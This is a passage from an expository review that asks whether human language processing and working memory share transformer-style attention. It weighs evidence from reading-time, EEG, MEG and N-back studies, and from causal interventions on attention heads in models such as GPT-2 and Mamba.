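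The anatomy is also consistent with more than one interpretation. Granier and Senn treat feedback to layer 1 as a source of keys, while König and Negrello treat it as queries. A dot product is the same in either order, so a dendrite that multiplies two inputs is compatible with both. To distinguish them, researchers would have to show which signal is shared by all the items being compared, as a query is, and which is paired with its own value, as a key is.

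Whether the simplified versions still count as transformer attention depends on which steps they keep. Linear attention should count, because it still compares a new query with recent keys and averages the values accordingly, and engineers use it in working transformers. But it is also a recurrent network, since it carries only H and g from one word to the next. Ellwood notes that it is equivalent to an older design in which one network rapidly rewrites the weights of another, so fast Hebbian synapses in the brain would support that design just as much. Ellwood's own neuron is a borderline case, because it compares queries with keys but usually passes on one value instead of an average.

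König and Negrello's version would count as transformer attention only if matches between changing queries and keys determine how much each hypercolumn receives of other hypercolumns' values. If the matches come from learned wiring instead, or if they change only the gain on a hypercolumn's own input, the cortex has context-dependent gain modulation, which neuroscientists described long before the transformer existed.

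## What evidence would show that the mechanism is shared?

Nobody has yet observed a complete neural circuit carrying out transformer attention, so the case for a shared mechanism rests mostly on resemblances between people and networks. A resemblance is weak evidence if other mechanisms would produce it too.

Ryu and Lewis, for example, found that attention in GPT-2 is more diffuse in sentences with agreement attraction, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table". But Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, point out that recurrent networks are also prone to agreement attraction. Recurrent networks have a compressed memory, and a blurred record of the two nouns could cause the same mistake as retrieving the wrong one.

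The earlier example of a researcher updating a 10% belief covered only matches, but failures to match matter too. Suppose the researcher starts with a 20% belief in a shared mechanism and can run one of two experiments. In the undemanding experiment, the predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.8 if it isn't. In the demanding one, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

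| Experiment | Belief if the result appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Undemanding | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) = 22% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.16) = 11% |
| Demanding | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 3% |

About 19 independent successes in undemanding experiments would raise the researcher's belief as much as one success in the demanding experiment. Successes are rarely independent, because studies often reuse the same stories and models. A failure in the undemanding experiment changes the researcher's belief more than a success does, which fits Guest and Martin's warning about reading too much into a match.

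Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but researchers can roughly estimate how likely a result would be without transformer attention by testing networks that don't have it.

### Five tests

The tests below run from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Result that would support a shared mechanism | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change one feature of a task and compare errors | People and transformers make the same unusual errors, which grow at similar rates | The change affects people and transformers differently |
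| Try matched networks without attention | They fit the human data clearly worse | They fit equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer attention |
| Change attention inside the network | The effect changes, and similar changes elsewhere in the network do much less | The effect survives |
| Make a corresponding change in a brain | The effect changes as it did in the network | The effect survives or changes in a different way |
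| Identify the circuit | Neurons compare a query with keys and average the values accordingly | The whole circuit behind the effect works without that comparison |

Researchers can change attention inside the network to learn which change to try in the brain, but changing the network alone shows nothing about the brain. If networks without attention fit the data just as well, the brain might still use transformer attention, but researchers would need other data to find out.

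### Errors that people and networks share

Shared errors are evidence of a shared mechanism only if other mechanisms don't predict them. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested one kind of error by mixing sums into sentences, so that every other item was a number or symbol. People and models had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. Some sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender".

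Earlier experiments found that people under heavy mental load rely more on what is plausible and less on grammar. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) behaved similarly, losing more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to solve sums than when they could ignore the sums. In four other models, including Llama-3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, the sums usually lowered accuracy as much when the models could ignore them. All seven use transformer attention, so the attention equation can't explain why they differ.

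The study has too little human data to settle much, with only 14 people left after exclusions. Their accuracy was lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, by 6.4 percentage points when they solved the sums and 3.5 points when they ignored them. The difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance. Almost any overloaded system might also make such errors, because guessing what is plausible takes less effort than working out who did what.

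Reading times allow a more precise comparison. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 475 people took to read the main verb of a sentence, such as "leaves" in "The violinist leaves the stage". It kept the subject and verb the same and varied the words between them. It then used surprisal from four language models to predict how much each insertion would slow people down, converting surprisal into milliseconds at a rate estimated from the Natural Stories reading times.

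| Words inserted after "violinist" | Slowdown in people | Slowdown predicted by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 22 ms | −1.8 to 1.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 49 ms | −2.1 to 0.0 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 93 ms | −1.4 to 2.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 14 ms | −3.2 to −0.2 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 ms | −0.9 to 1.7 ms |

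The predictions were far too small, although surprisal at the verb, at least in the neural networks, ranked the three four-word insertions in the same order as people's reading times. But readers were faster after nine words than after four words of the same kind. Nusbaumer and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the first clause may give readers practice for the second.

This counts against surprisal as a full account of the difficulty, but not specifically against transformer attention, because all four models failed and only two were transformers. The other two were Mamba, a recurrent model, and a model that only counted short word sequences. The study did not test attention entropy. If attention entropy also failed to rise where people slow down, that would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism.

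### Networks without attention

*Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a 2021 comparison of 43 models in which transformers predicted brain recordings better than recurrent networks did. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that recurrent networks did better before training and that transformers overtook them only after it. The transformers' advantage therefore depended on what they had learned, not on attention alone.

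Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, can match transformers of the same size on many language tasks. Michaelov and colleagues compared both with Pythia, a family of transformers. All three were trained on the same text in similar sizes, from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters.

The team used surprisal from each model to predict human responses in 12 datasets. Six contained reading times. The other six contained measurements of the N400, a dip in the EEG that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected.

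*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared the order in which brains and networks process a word. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity (MEG), which change within fractions of a second. For nine layers of each network, the team measured how long after a word began brain activity best matched that layer. In most networks, deeper layers matched later activity.

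| Human data | Which networks did better | Study |
|---|---|---|
| N400, six datasets | Mamba and RWKV, in most comparisons | Michaelov and colleagues |
| Eye movements, two datasets | Transformers | Michaelov and colleagues |
| Other reading times, four datasets | Transformers in two, Mamba and RWKV in one, no clear winner in one | Michaelov and colleagues |
| Reading times at every word | No difference, even for counts of short word sequences | Nusbaumer and colleagues |
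| Reading times at a distant verb | Transformers and Mamba about equal, word-sequence counts far behind | Nusbaumer and colleagues |
| Order of brain responses | Transformers and Mamba both match | Raugel and colleagues |

Most differences between designs are small. Among models of similar size, only Mamba's disadvantage on eye movements remained statistically significant after Michaelov and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. A model's size usually mattered more than its design.

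The smallest Mamba had the highest correlation with reading times at verbs nine words from their subjects. Its correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for most other networks. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that its limited memory may resemble people's. But this result comes from only 120 sentences, so the margin of error is about ±0.15, and the larger Mambas had no such lead.

The MEG results are the clearest. The match in timing appears in Mamba, which has no transformer attention, and is much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, which have attention but can also use later words in the text. Attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the match. Training, size and context mattered more. The match was absent in untrained networks and not significant in the smallest Pythia model. In a version of Llama, the correlation rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words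 of context.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from fMRI of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Networks of different designs predicted brain activity in all three languages. The paper suggests that these predictions may mostly reflect word meanings that brains and networks share, which would make them less informative about shared computations.

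Ordinary reading may rely on a mechanism even simpler than a recurrent network. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared eye movements with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words in large collections of text. The frequencies of single words and pairs correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. The Pythia language models also fit reading times best early in training, when their predictions most resembled these simple counts.

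Michaelov and Levy explain this by how fast people read. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response linked to activating its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they see it. The eyes therefore often move on before the brain has fully combined the word with its context. Michaelov and Levy don't rule out that readers connect distant words. But such connections may have little effect on average reading times in ordinary text, so those averages are a poor place to look for evidence of retrieval.

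When a verb is far from its subject, counts of short word sequences fail because the sequences don't include the subject. A network must carry information across the gap, and so far it seems to matter little whether it uses attention or a recurrent memory.

Attention-free networks can also provide measures of processing difficulty. For each token, Mamba computes a timestep, a number that controls how much the token changes the network's memory. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) uses this number to predict how long people take to process a word. A match between attention entropy and reading times would be stronger evidence for a shared mechanism if entropy clearly predicted reading times better than Mamba's timesteps do.

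Mamba is an imperfect control, however, because the current input affects what it keeps and discards, which makes it more like transformer attention than older recurrent networks are. Linear attention, also a recurrent network, is closer still. A better set of controls would include networks that predict text equally well and differ only in whether they can look up earlier items by content. But at the same size, Mamba predicts text better than Pythia, and RWKV predicts it worse.

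### Do attention weights show what caused an output?

If changing a network's attention weights barely affects its output, a match between those weights and human data is weak evidence of how either system works. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly using recurrent networks with a single attention step.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks to classify texts and answer questions. They compared each word's attention weight with how strongly the output depended on that word. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47. They could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same answer. For example, one network classified a film review as negative while giving a high weight to "waste". When they moved the weight to "was", the output stayed the same.

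Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted afterwards are not an equally good explanation. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the score for telling hockey posts from baseball posts only from 0.942 to 0.934 (out of 1), but lowered the score for identifying patients with diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706.

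Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the learned ones as much as possible. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation of an output, though not necessarily the only one.

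Both sides were partly right, because an attention weight can contain useful information without causing a particular answer. Researchers therefore have to check each case. Naim and Asher (2024) later argued in *On explaining with attention matrices* that part of a transformer's attention matrix does help cause its predictions, and they developed a way to separate this part from the rest.

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) ran a causal test directly relevant to research on reading. They studied the four heads in GPT-2 that Ryu and Lewis had found to attend from verbs to their subjects. One sentence began "The flower by the bed is" and could continue with "blooming", which suits a flower, or "made", which suits a bed. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads at "is" to attend only to "bed". If GPT-2 relies on these heads to find the subject, it should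 then prefer "made".

They scored the model's preference from 0, where it behaves as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if "flower" were. Suppose the model, choosing between the two continuations, gives "blooming" a probability of 90% after "The flower is" and 10% after "The bed is". If it gave "blooming" 50% after the full sentence, the score would be 0.5.

The average score across the sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still usually favoured the real subject. The team also compared these four subject heads with random sets of four other heads. The subject heads did not have a significantly larger effect on the choice between the two continuations, but they did, narrowly, on a measure that covered every possible next word.

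GPT-2 probably has several ways to find the subject. The other 140 heads were still working normally, and earlier layers could have added information about "flower" to the vector at "bed" before the four heads used it. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 can find a subject without attention.

A head's attention weights might closely track people's difficulties even if the network barely depends on that head. This is a problem for studies that use a single head as a model of human retrieval. Before comparing a head with people, researchers should show that changing it makes the network produce the error they want to explain.

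### Why people and language models fail at N-back

The best example of such a test comes from research on working memory. In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "r, t, r" is a match. People do worse as N grows, and their errors concentrate on lures, which are letters that match one close to, but not at, the position N places back.

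*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Dongyu Gong, October 2026) examines the same pattern in transformers, using 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong gave each model lists of 24 letters, along with solved examples and the correct answers to earlier letters. He measured performance with d′ (d-prime), which is 0 for guessing and rises as the model gets better at telling matches from non-matches.

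The typical d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, models typically labeled 79% of lures that were one position off as matches, but only 4% of other non-matches.

The errors on lures had two possible explanations. In the precision account, softmax spreads attention over neighbouring letters, so the model partly retrieves the wrong one. In the interference account, the model retrieves the right letter, but traces of other letters distort its decision. Both accounts predict these errors, so behaviour alone could not separate them.

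Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most, then checked where they attended when a model missed a real match. If attention were imprecise, these heads should have attended elsewhere. The heads were typically off target on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back.

When models fell for a lure, the heads usually attended more to a neighbouring position than to the correct one. These heads search for the current letter, which is in the wrong place on a lure trial, so this pattern is weaker evidence for the precision account than it seems. To test whether the model had the information it needed to reject a lure, Gong trained a simple classifier to read a letter's position from the model's internal vectors. Even when the model had wrongly answered "match", the classifier typically recognised 95% of the lures at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. The model therefore had the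 information but made little use of it in its decision.

Gong then changed the networks while they did the task, at 2-, 3- and 4-back. The table shows the typical change in d′.

| Change to the network | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the non-targets were | +0.60 |
| Remove the same amount of unrelated information | −0.03 |
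| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Weakening the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the largest model, it raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's normal score at 2-back. False alarms fell from about 20–30% to about 10%, while the share of real matches detected hardly changed. Gong concludes that the models fail mainly because of interference during readout, when they use what they have retrieved.

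Weakening the other letters improves performance, but this alone does not establish interference, because it would also help if attention leaked onto neighbouring letters. Sharpening is a better test of leakage, but it cannot help if a head gives its highest score to the lure. The case for interference depends on all the results together, and it is stronger for missed matches, where attention was on target, than for lures.

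This study's controls make it a good example for other studies to follow. Disabling random heads did not hurt performance, so the important heads cause part of it. Removing unrelated information did not help, so the improvement came specifically from weakening the letters.

The study also includes networks without attention. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, solved the task at every N when its memory held 512 numbers. With only 32, its d′ fell from 8.2 at 1-back to 1.8 at 6-back. A relative of Mamba fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512. Small two-layer transformers could learn the task with almost no decline. Networks without attention can therefore get worse as N grows, and transformers don't have to. Many mechanisms would produce this decline, as with the result of the undemanding experiment.

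Gong did not repeat the letter-weakening experiment on the attention-free networks. If weakening the letters helped them just as much, people might share interference at readout with many kinds of network, so it would not be evidence for transformer attention in particular.

### What remains to test in people

The N-back study has no new human data. Its conclusion agrees with theories in which people hold several items in memory that compete when needed. But Gong points out that when a person gives a wrong answer, their behaviour cannot show whether they retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one. Researchers can observe both steps in the networks.

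Brain recordings might show whether people and language models fail at the same stage. Researchers could first learn which pattern of activity goes with each letter, then look for those patterns when someone misses a match. If the correct letter's pattern appeared on most misses, the stage would be the same. If a neighbouring letter's pattern appeared instead, people would be retrieving the wrong letter, and the similar scores of people and models would come from different mechanisms.

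Even the first result would be only a correlation, so the next step is to intervene in a brain and check whether the effect matches the network's. Weakening the traces of the other letters should reduce false alarms without reducing correct matches, and an equally strong disruption elsewhere should not have this effect. No current method can weaken individual letters in a person's memory, so researchers may have to start with coarser changes or with animals. Kozachkov and colleagues' plan to silence astrocytes and König and Negrello's plan to disrupt feedback would be experiments of this kind.

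Even if matching interventions had the same effect on a brain and a transformer, that would not prove that neurons compare queries with keys, because other circuits might react in the same way. Convolutional networks have shown human-like cueing effects, so quite different designs can learn the same behaviour. Researchers would have to find the neurons that carry the query, the keys and the values, and show that the comparison of query with keys determines how much each value contributes.

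If such a circuit follows the attention equation, adding or removing an item should leave the ratio between the other items' weights exactly the same, as long as the query and their keys don't change. In the worked example of the formula, the first item had about 2.7 times the weight of the second, whether or not the third was masked. In a winner-take-all circuit, a new item can change the ratio between the others.

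In softmax, adding a third item doesn't change the ratio between the weights of the first two. If that ratio changed in the brain, it would count against softmax. If it stayed the same, other mechanisms that divide by a shared total would still be possible, including the normalization model of visual cortex. To rule those out, researchers could change the query while keeping the items the same, and check whether each item's influence changes with how well it matches the query. If an item's influence depended only on fixed wiring or stimulus strength, the circuit would not be using transformer attention.
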